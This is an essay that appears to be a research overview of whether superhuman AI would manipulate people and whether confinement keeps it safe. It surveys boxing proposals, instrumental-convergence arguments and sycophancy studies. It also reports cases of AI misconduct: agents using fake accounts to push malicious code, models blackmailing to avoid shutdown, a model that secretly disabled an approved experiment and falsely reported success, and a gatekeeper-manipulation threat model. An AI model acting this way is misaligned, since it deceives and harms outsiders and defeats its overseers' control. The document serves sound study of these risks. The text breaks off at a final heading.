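# Would a smarter-than-human AI manipulate people, and would limiting its access to the physical world keep it safe?

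## What is the worry, and what is the proposed remedy?

A smarter-than-human AI, or superintelligence, would outperform the best people at nearly all mental work, including planning and dealing with people. Computer scientists and philosophers have asked since the early 1950s how people could keep control of such a machine. One worry is that an AI that understands people better than they understand each other might get its way by manipulating them, without force. A common proposal is confinement (also called boxing or containment), which means restricting the AI's contact with the outside world. The AI might run on a sealed computer or inside a simulated world, or it might lack the tools, machines and laboratories through which it could act.

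An AI may surpass humans at some skills before it surpasses them at "nearly all mental work." *The Problem*, an essay arguing that superintelligence is dangerous, predicts that weaker AIs will have an odd mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills. If so, an AI could become a formidable persuader well before it met the definition above, or it could be superb at mathematics and clumsy with people.

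### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through any form of communication, and it can be honest. For example, a used-car salesperson might show a customer the service record, let them drive the car and explain why it suits a family of five.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can weigh. For example, a car salesperson might notice that a customer is anxious about a daughter who has just learned to drive, and talk about crashes until the customer stops comparing prices. This is manipulation even if everything the salesperson says is true. Deception is one means of manipulation. It means causing someone to believe something false because that serves the deceiver's aim, as when the salesperson invents another buyer who is coming at five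 o'clock.

In coercion, by contrast, the salesperson refuses to return the keys to the customer's old car until the customer signs. The customer understands the situation, but refusing would mean being left without the car. Coercing someone requires something to withhold or some harm to threaten, and confinement takes away many of the ways an AI could get such leverage. It does much less against persuasion and manipulation, which require only that the AI can communicate with someone.

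The line between honest persuasion and manipulation is not always sharp. An appeal to fear can be honest, for example, when it warns a driver that bad brakes could cause a crash. Researchers also draw the line in different places. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), which presents research from Google DeepMind, contrasts an AI that gives someone facts for a healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push the person into a decision that damages their health. King's definition of harmful manipulation therefore includes a bad outcome as well as a bad method. When an AI is trying to get something from its keepers, the method is the better test, because a guard whom it tricks into opening a door may suffer no harm at the time and may even believe he has done some good.

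King also distinguishes propensity, which is how often an AI tries to manipulate, from efficacy, which is how often the attempt changes what people believe or do. A salesperson who tries a trick on every customer and fools nobody has high propensity and low efficacy. King's main concern is misuse, where a person sets an AI to manipulate other people. The older worry is that an AI might manipulate people for its own purposes, for instance to stay switched on so that it can pursue its other aims. Researchers call a goal that an agent pursues for the sake of its other aims an instrumental goal.

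### Degrees of confinement

The strictest arrangement is a machine with no output at all. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, described its physical side in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), a paper on confined AIs. The computer might sit in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, with no mechanical arms and as few moving parts as possible. Concrete could surround the cage, and a gatekeeper (in most discussions, a person who can grant or refuse a confined AI more access) could stand ready to destroy the computer with explosives. Armstrong preferred crude barriers to clever ones because an AI might defeat an advanced electronic lock but could not break down a wall without limbs.

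An AI that cannot communicate with anyone cannot manipulate anyone, but it also cannot do anything useful, so its owners have every reason to open a communication channel. Even inspecting the AI's internal computations opens one, because whoever inspects them is reading something the AI has shaped.

Keeping an AI in a simulated world is a slightly looser restriction. A virtual environment is a simulated or isolated computer setting designed to let an AI act without affecting anything outside. Engineers call the isolated kind a sandbox. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in 2010 that people keep new AIs in simulated worlds until they understood how the AIs tended to behave. The makers could watch an AI build, trade or fight there. But what they see is still the AI's output, and an AI that worked out it was in a simulation could behave well because it was being watched. The simulation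 also runs on a real computer, and flaws in that computer might let the AI affect the outside world.

Armstrong considered running one simulated computer inside another, to add false layers of reality, but thought this less useful than wiping the AI's memory after every run. He ranked restricting the information the AI receives lower still. An AI could infer a great deal from the questions people ask it, and they could not measure how much they had revealed.

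The next proposal is a sealed computer that gives only text answers. Bostrom uses the term "oracle" for an AI that may affect the world only through its answers to questions. The amount of information that gets out depends on the form of the answers. If the oracle may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each reply carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. A probability to three figures picks out one of roughly a thousand values, which is about 10 bits, and a page of free text carries thousands. Narrow answers slow down any attempt to persuade someone, but a hundred three-way replies can still carry nearly 160 bits, enough to spell out a short phrase.

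Counting the bits in an oracle's answers also ignores their content. Armstrong points out that an oracle could steer people through what its replies say, for example by pushing research in one direction, even if no reply contained a hidden message. He considers social engineering to be a boxed AI's most dangerous tool. It means gaining access by exploiting people's trust and weaknesses, and it can be done through text alone.

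An AI with an internet connection can do more than read, even if it has no accounts or money. Requesting a web page sends a message to somebody else's computer, and the AI's keepers do not control how that computer responds. The connection might also let the AI reach strangers, whereas a sealed machine talks only to a handful of people whom its owners have chosen and perhaps trained. If the AI can get a message to a stranger who has accounts and money, that person can act for it.

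The loosest of these arrangements gives the AI digital tools but no direct control of physical equipment such as robots, factories or laboratories. It may write and run code, send email and spend from a payment account, which makes it an agent, meaning an AI that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The AI can still message or pay people and companies to do things for it, including a good deal of physical work. Software also runs much of the world's machinery, so keeping the AI from controlling machines depends on how well other people have secured their equipment.

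Each loosening of the restrictions makes the AI more useful, but it also means more people have to resist manipulation, from a few guards under the tightest restrictions to anyone with an email address under the loosest.

### How the idea developed

Alan Turing had thought of the off switch by 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a passage in which he imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he added that humans as a species would still feel humbled. He does not seem to have relied on the switch. In another text from about that year, which *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) cites, he expected the machines to take control at some point.

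I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that an "explosion" of machine-designed machines might lead to utopia or to extermination. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than itself. People would then never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

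As an article on the website Gizmodo complains, people who quote the passage often leave out both that condition and the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. The condition is also odd, because people would learn to control the machine by following its advice, which is safe only if the machine is already docile.

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced the idea of physical containment. The book was mainly about nanotechnology, the building of things at the scale of molecules, and it proposed sealed laboratories for dangerous experiments. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, explains that to a device a thousandth of a millimeter across, a wall one centimeter thick is like a wall kilometers thick to a person. Drexler proposed that people similarly confine advanced AI, study what it produced and use the results that proved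 safe. An important difference is that a sealed laboratory can keep its products inside, whereas an AI produces information, and people have to let some of it out to use it.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He imagined a person locked in a house with only a thin data connection to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. Sooner or later, Vinge argued, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, an hour for the masters gives the prisoner over a century to think. Vinge saw a mind of higher quality than ours as a bigger problem than a faster one. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight, and he thought that a mind of higher quality than ours would differ from us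 just as profoundly.

The story is persuasive, but it assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that the masters act on advice they cannot fully check. The first assumption is a claim about the prisoner's aims and needs its own argument. As for the second, the masters could refuse to act on such advice, but then they would have little reason to keep the prisoner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later turned the situation into a game in which one person plays the AI and another plays the guard.

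### Limiting what an AI can do and shaping what it wants

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorts these ideas into two groups. Capability control limits what an AI can do. It includes confining the AI, restricting its computing power or information, rewarding it for cooperating, and setting tripwires that shut it down when it misbehaves. Motivation selection shapes the AI's goals by giving it explicit rules, limiting the scope of its goals, or having it work out what people would wish for. Most researchers now call this side of the problem alignment, which means making an AI's aims and conduct match what people intend.

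The owner of the car dealership has the same choice. She can record sales calls and limit what a salesperson may promise, or she can hire someone who does not want to cheat customers. The recordings help only if somebody listens to them and recognizes the tricks.

Bostrom recommends capability control only as a supplement, for reasons much like hers. Confinement has to block every way out, including ways its designers never thought of, and the AI would be better than they are at finding them. The people guarding it can also make mistakes. Tighter limits make the AI less useful, so its owners will be constantly tempted to relax them. And unless they plan to confine it forever, the outcome will eventually depend on its aims. Tight confinement also has a drawback that Vinge had raised against built-in rules. Rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted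 rivals, and people would then favor the rivals.

Confinement is still useful, because nobody can directly inspect an AI's aims. Armstrong writes that training an AI toward safe behavior by reward is much easier than writing down exactly what it should value, but the result is also much harder to check. Today's leading systems are trained, and as long as their makers are unsure what they have made, limits on what the systems can do reduce the damage from a mistake. In 2013, before anyone had a very capable AI to confine, Armstrong thought that people already had a good idea of how to impose such limits, and that research on motives would therefore bring larger gains.

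Would a smarter-than-human AI manipulate people, and how well would it do it? Would limiting its access to the physical world keep it safe? These questions are connected because any arrangement that gets some use out of the AI leaves somebody who can widen its access or carry out its suggestions, and the limits can fail if the AI manipulates that person.

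## Why might a smarter-than-human AI manipulate people?

An AI might manipulate people because it helps the AI reach some other goal, because its training rewarded it for pleasing or misleading them, because it learned to from human writing, or because somebody told it to. The first explanation is the oldest and most disputed, and the only one that requires the AI to have lasting aims of its own.

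### Manipulation as a means to other goals

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with harmless goals could still be harmful, because almost any advanced AI would protect its goals from modification, protect itself from harm and try to acquire resources.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) divides the argument into two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so a superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same few intermediate goals, because these would help with a wide range of final goals. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, getting smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources.

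Bostrom's list of intermediate goals does not include manipulation, but an AI could use it to reach them, because people control the computers, the money and the off switch. Fortune (2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicting that smart AIs will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and "to get more control". An AI with either subgoal would have a reason to influence whoever could switch it off. But Bostrom cautions that his thesis predicts only the intermediate goals, not the particular actions an agent would take to reach them. The conclusion that an AI will manipulate its supervisor to keep running also depends on assuming that the AI plans ahead, that the supervisor controls something it needs, that misleading the supervisor works better than being honest, and that none of the AI's other goals outweighs the gain.

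An example with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on the last two assumptions. Suppose an AI agent has to move a company's records to a new system over a weekend, and a supervisor can halt the work if it looks risky. If the agent reports every warning sign and lets her judge freely, it finishes the job with probability 0.70. If it misleads her by playing the warnings down, it finishes with probability 0.95. Suppose also that the agent values the finished job at 1 and being dishonest at −*c*. Honesty is then worth 0.70 to the agent, and misleading her is worth 0.95 − *c*. The agent does better by misleading her if *c* is less than 0.25, a quarter of the value of the job, even if it has no malice and no interest in power.

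Changes to the agent's aims or its situation can reverse the result or make it worse:

| Change (*c* = 0 unless stated) | Value of honesty | Value of misleading her | Better choice for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.95 | Misleading |
| Dishonesty costs the agent 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 | Honesty |
| She discovers the deception 30% of the time and cancels the job | 0.70 | 0.67 | Honesty |
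| The agent sees no value in a job she would have halted | 0.70 | 0.70 | Tie |
| She has no power to halt the job | 0.95 | 0.95 | Tie |
| The agent can finish little of the work without access that only she can grant | 0.20 | 0.95 | Misleading |

If she would only cancel the job on discovery, honesty is the agent's better option once the chance of discovery exceeds about 26%. If the agent would also lose future work worth four such jobs, honesty is better once the chance exceeds about 5%. The risk of discovery becomes a weaker safeguard as the agent gets better at hiding things.

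Changing what the agent values is more robust. The extra 0.25 comes entirely from weekends when an informed supervisor would have stopped the work. An agent that wants what she would want if she knew the facts gains nothing from finishing on those weekends, so even a slight dislike of dishonesty is enough to make it choose honesty.

The threshold is proportional to the job's value, so a fixed dislike of dishonesty may not be enough. If the agent counts misleading someone as a loss of 10 units, it will be honest about any job worth less than 40 units and dishonest about any job worth more. Such an AI could be honest in all its everyday work and still mislead people when the stakes were high. An agent that followed a rule against deception without weighing it against other goals would not have this weakness.

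The last row of the table matters most for confinement. Restricting an AI's access takes away some of its means, but it also makes the gatekeeper's consent more valuable to it. The agent in that row would stay honest only if dishonesty lost it three quarters of the job's value. An AI that can do its whole job inside the box doesn't have this incentive to be dishonest.

### Training that rewards approval

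An AI could also learn to manipulate people without planning to. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers also use customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These methods measure what people think of an answer, so training can reward a chatbot for flattering people or making its answers look better than they are.

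In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

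In those first runs, every user rewarded bad behavior. The team then varied the share of users who did so in the conversations about personal problems. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to identify them from cues in their background and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible, but the result held without that hint.

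The remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training material. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of making bookings. Scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often didn't change after the harmful training.

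Williams and colleagues studied a model that is tiny by today's standards, with no real users. Their study shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in practice. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with human raters when less was at stake.

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, began flattering users after an update. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account, it listed several changes that may have contributed, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025).

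Later work explains when training on approval has this effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized form of training that multiplies the probability of each possible answer by *e*^(β*r*) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the training favors answers with higher rewards. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's mistake half the time, and every answer that agrees earns one point more than every answer that corrects the mistake. The trained model agrees 73% of the time with β = 1 and 88% of the time with β = 2. If corrections earned the extra point instead, the same training would increase the rate of corrections by the same amount.

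Shapira and colleagues then tested whether real reward models favor answers that agree with a user's false beliefs. For each question in which a user expressed a false belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the error scored higher on average. Selecting more aggressively for reward made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. To prevent the increase, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a falsehood, with the penalty just large enough to cancel the effect. They derived this correction mathematically but did not test it in training, and it needs a detector that can recognize subtle agreement.

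Approval training therefore encourages deception only where raters tend to prefer the misleading answer. For a smarter-than-human AI, this could happen often because people would be rating work they could not fully check.

### Learning from human text

According to Fortune (2023), Hinton also predicts that AIs will be very good at convincing people because their training will have included every novel and the works of Machiavelli. Storyboard18 reports that he thinks models have already picked up manipulative skills simply by learning to predict the next word. To predict the next line of a con artist's letter, for example, a model has to learn something about how con artists work.

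Imitation explains well how an AI could learn to manipulate people, but it explains less well why it would do so. The training text also contains detectives, honest friends and many warnings about con artists, and a model learns to write all of them. For imitation to lead to manipulation, something has to prompt the model to act like a con artist, such as a situation that resembles a story about a scheming machine, and later training has to have failed to suppress that behavior. A model's inclination to manipulate also need not match its skill. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study of 10,101 people by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), found that how often a model tried to manipulate them did not reliably predict how well it succeeded.

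### Following instructions

The simplest reason an AI might manipulate people is that somebody wants it to. This requires only a person with a motive and access to the AI, and an AI that complies.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 invented situations. They recorded which of two options a model recommended when given no goal, then told it to get the customer to choose the other one. In one case, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

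Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 of them used the customer's distress or money worries to do it. Among the nine open-source models, a plain instruction raised the share of replies that pushed this option from 14% to 54%. To check whether the models were targeting vulnerable people, Jiang and colleagues compared customers who said money was tight with otherwise identical customers who said it was not an issue. The instruction made these models use both groups' statements as leverage more often, but the increase was 10 percentage points larger for customers who said money was tight.

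The plain instruction specified only the outcome, and the models came up with the pressure themselves. This looks like a small example of the instrumental argument, since the models were given a goal and used manipulation to pursue it, although they may just have been imitating sales talk. The situations were artificial single exchanges, and the study did not measure whether real customers would have given in.

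Someone could use a much more capable AI to manipulate voters or a rival's staff. Confining the AI offers little protection if the person instructing it is one of the people responsible for confining it.

### Does intelligence bring a desire for power?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for years, has long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. In his view, people want to dominate each other because they evolved as social animals that competed for rank. A machine has no such history, so it would not have this drive unless somebody built it in. He also argues that the people who most want power are seldom the most intelligent.

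Bostrom accepts much of this. He writes that an artificial mind need not care about rivalry, reputation or even survival for their own sake. But he does not think instrumental goals depend on drives. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return, he notes, yet people do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other goals. According to MIT Sloan, Hinton likewise says that AI lacks inherent human motivations such as staying alive, but would quickly realize that control helps with other goals.

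LeCun's argument refutes the idea that any intelligent system must want power. It doesn't affect the weekend job example, where the agent's only goal is to move some records, and it has little bearing on manipulation that results from approval training or from instructions.

### Does the instrumental argument prove too much?

Several philosophers grant that an AI's goals could give it reasons to seek power, but deny that this tells us much about what it would do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail.

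Gallow then asks what we could predict about a superintelligence if we knew nothing about its desires and treated them as a random draw from all possible desires. He proves that, for any two actions in a one-off decision, the AI is equally likely to prefer either one. When there are more options, or a series of decisions, he finds that the AI would lean toward actions that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and leave it more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources. The bias toward preserving desires is in dispute, since Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

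On this view, the weekend example works only because it assumes the agent wants the job done. An agent with random desires might just as easily want its supervisor to know the truth, or the job to fail.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that showing that AIs will disempower humanity would require showing that they want power so much that they would accept humanity's disempowerment to get it.

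Thorstad also criticizes a well-known theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, the theorem is that if you take any assignment of rewards to situations and shuffle the rewards, then under most of the shuffled versions an AI would do best by keeping its options open. Being switched off is a dead end, so under most versions the AI would do best by avoiding it. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep and that it can never leave. By the same theorem, the AI would now do best under most versions by going there. If that is a real prediction, adding such a network would be an easy fix for the danger. If it is not, then counting shuffled rewards tells us little about how an actual AI would treat being switched off.

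I find these objections convincing against the claim that almost any superintelligence would try to take over.

These objections are weaker against the claim that an AI might mislead its supervisor. Companies train AIs to finish jobs, as the weekend example assumes, rather than picking their desires at random. They can also train AIs to have scruples. But misleading a supervisor is a much smaller step than seizing power. Thorstad would not rob a bank, but he admits he might bend his scruples from time to time. Similarly, many employees who would never steal have played down a problem to their boss.

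Defenders of the instrumental argument have also become more modest. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) concludes that the argument contains "at least an element of truth" but may predict little, because without knowing an agent's final goals, one often cannot say which of its options would give it more power. Tarsney thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends the argument against Gallow, grants that knowing the direction of a motive without its strength gives "an incentive, not a prediction". In the weekend example, the agent has a motive to mislead the supervisor if doing so raises the chance of success, but what it does depends on whether *c* is above or below 0.25.

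### Can training make an AI value honesty?

If developers can train a model to please people, they can presumably also train it to be honest with them. The customer-service study offers some support for this. GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, pushed the company's option in 67% of its replies after a plain instruction. The much newer GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1% of its replies, even when the instruction described the goal as company policy or offered points for success. GPT-5.4-mini, released between the two, pushed the option in 31% of its replies, but it advised a customer short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safeguards within the model are possible.

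Thorstad adds that language models understand morality well enough not to take a badly worded goal literally. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it would not and gave sensible reasons.

But a model that knows the right answer may not act on it. GPT-4o began flattering its users after an April 2025 update. The results for GPT-6.1-sol are better evidence because they show what a model did when told to push people, but they cover single exchanges with little at stake for the model. The model that Williams and colleagues trained often passed standard tests while singling out 2% of its users to manipulate. Testing a smarter AI would be even harder, because it might recognize the tests and because a dislike of dishonesty strong enough to keep it honest in small tasks may be too weak in large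 ones.

### Inevitable, likely or possible?

Manipulation by a smarter-than-human AI is more than a bare possibility, but the arguments do not show that it is inevitable. Models have already learned to manipulate simulated users for approval, and most of those in the customer-service study exploited people's worries when they had a sales target. However, modest changes to an agent's aims make manipulation counterproductive, and at least one recent model mostly declines to push customers even when instructed to.

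The evidence best supports the view that some manipulation is likely if developers train an AI to get results or approval, people can block what it is trying to do, and nobody has made it value honesty more than what it could gain by deceiving them. A sustained campaign to take control from people would require much more ambitious aims, and the arguments show only that such a campaign is possible.

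Greater intelligence could make an AI either more or less likely to manipulate people. A smarter agent would be better at misleading its supervisor and less likely to get caught, but it would also be better at doing the job safely and at explaining honestly why she should let it continue. If honesty succeeded 93% of the time instead of 70%, misleading her would add only two percentage points, so even a weak commitment to honesty would prevent it.

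## Do today's AI systems manipulate people without being told to?

Today's AI systems sometimes manipulate people without being told to. In July 2026, an AI agent trying to solve a computer-security puzzle invented several people and used them to pressure a stranger to accept harmful code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Estimating how often this happens is much harder, because most of the evidence comes from tests, and some newer models often suspect they are being tested.

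### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most advanced AI models. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a test in which agents had to solve a security puzzle, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

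In the worst case, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it could reach its target through a small software project that accepts suggestions from the public. Using a fake account, it proposed a change containing harmful code. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the project's maintainer. The agent replied, "I don't think your warning is fair", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. It also edited its earlier work to look harmless and used a second fake account to vouch for the first. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Demir did not realize he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his own conclusion. He checked the code again, and the maintainer rejected the change.

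AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant.

AISI thinks the agent deceived people as a by-product of trying to finish its task. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and not told the agents to avoid tricking people. Internet access let Mythos 5 reach the maintainer, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 lied. A configuration error also led some agents to believe they could not solve the puzzle within its intended limits. The error is not a full explanation, because in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed. The agents did not break out of their test environment, unlike the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face the same month.

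### Did the agent think the people were real?

At first, AISI could not say whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. Mythos 5 had called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed that, its lies were more like bluffing in a game.

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation without internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They took the work summary the agent was relying on just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it went back to the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs when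 the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was fake. For example, it argued that real programmers rarely advertise that they use AI tools, and that dates in 2026 showed its surroundings were artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid argument, all of which favored the view that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favored models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Their evidence for this is indirect, because they did not have details of the training.

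The agent's apparent belief is therefore a weak excuse. A car salesperson who always decides that the customer can afford the more expensive model may be sincere, but the customer still needs protection from him. This kind of reasoning also makes an AI harder to supervise, because anyone who reads it will see an agent that seems to think it is harming nobody. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

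### How common is this behavior?

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated security puzzles to see whether they would attack outsiders:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
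| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Delivering harmful code and manipulating someone are different acts, though they often occurred together. Claude Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs and got as far as influencing a simulated human reviewer in 6%. These figures may be too low, because most of its runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

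The table shows zero for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged an attack to be wrong or out of bounds. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, a suspicion that Mythos 5 voiced in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had better aims or were just better at spotting the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it said that the results from its tools were fabricated.

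Anthropic's records suggest that severe cases are rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts of its models at work, many of them from training and testing. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and nothing else as serious. It did not include AISI's incident. But the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it wasn't designed to catch a chatbot that pressures the person it is talking to.

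### What happens when a chatbot has a side to argue?

The most direct measurement of manipulation in conversation comes from Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The researchers asked 10,101 participants from the UK, the US and India for their views on a public policy, a choice of investments or a choice of health supplements. About a third then read cards that argued mostly for one side. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. The researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics on half of these people. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive people or make up facts.

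Another AI model checked Gemini's replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as false promises and appeals to fear or guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when Gemini was told only to persuade them. Some of that 8.8% may have been honest warnings. The study did not measure how often Gemini uses these tactics when it has no side to argue.

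The results for each subject show how loosely attempts and success were connected:

- **Public policy:** Both versions of the chatbot did better than the cards at strengthening people's views, changing their minds and getting them to sign a petition. There was no significant difference between the two versions, even though one used manipulative tactics in over three times as many of its replies.
- **Investments:** Both versions did better than the cards at changing people's preferences and getting them to stake a small bonus on their choice. The instructions to manipulate helped only with strengthening a preference that people already had.
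- **Health supplements:** The chatbot with manipulative instructions changed more minds than the cards did. The one with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences. Neither had a significant effect on what people did.

The mismatch may be partly because some tactics backfire. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged others or made the person it was talking to doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the chatbot might, for example, have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Ordinary arguments may also have caused most of the changes of mind in both versions, since the study counted any change as a success, whether or not manipulation had caused it.

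The results also varied between countries, especially between India and the other two. King cautions that behavior in this controlled setting may not predict behavior in the real world.

### Blackmail and other staged temptations

In Anthropic's well-known blackmail tests of 2025, researchers placed models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In one scenario, a model that managed a company's email learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he kept them running.

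The scenario was highly artificial, since the researchers had planted the compromising information and left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown. The tests show models will sometimes choose blackmail when a situation points strongly toward it, but not how often that would happen in a real office. Blackmail is also coercion rather than manipulation. To threaten the executive, the model needed only damaging information and a way to send a message.

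In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. But they found other failures in new simulations. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to part of an experiment that the project's leader had approved. It secretly disabled that part, reported that the run had succeeded, and admitted what it had done only when she asked pointed questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened secretly in 11 of 20 runs. Of the 11 other models, one did so once and the rest never did, although most sometimes interfered openly. In another simulation, models coached people to disclose confidential information.

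Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found some. Their figures are therefore poor estimates of how often models misbehave, and a low figure for a particular model may only mean that they hadn't found a scenario that would make it misbehave.

Lynch and colleagues also describe a case from outside testing. An autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

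### Will models persuade people of harmful things on request?

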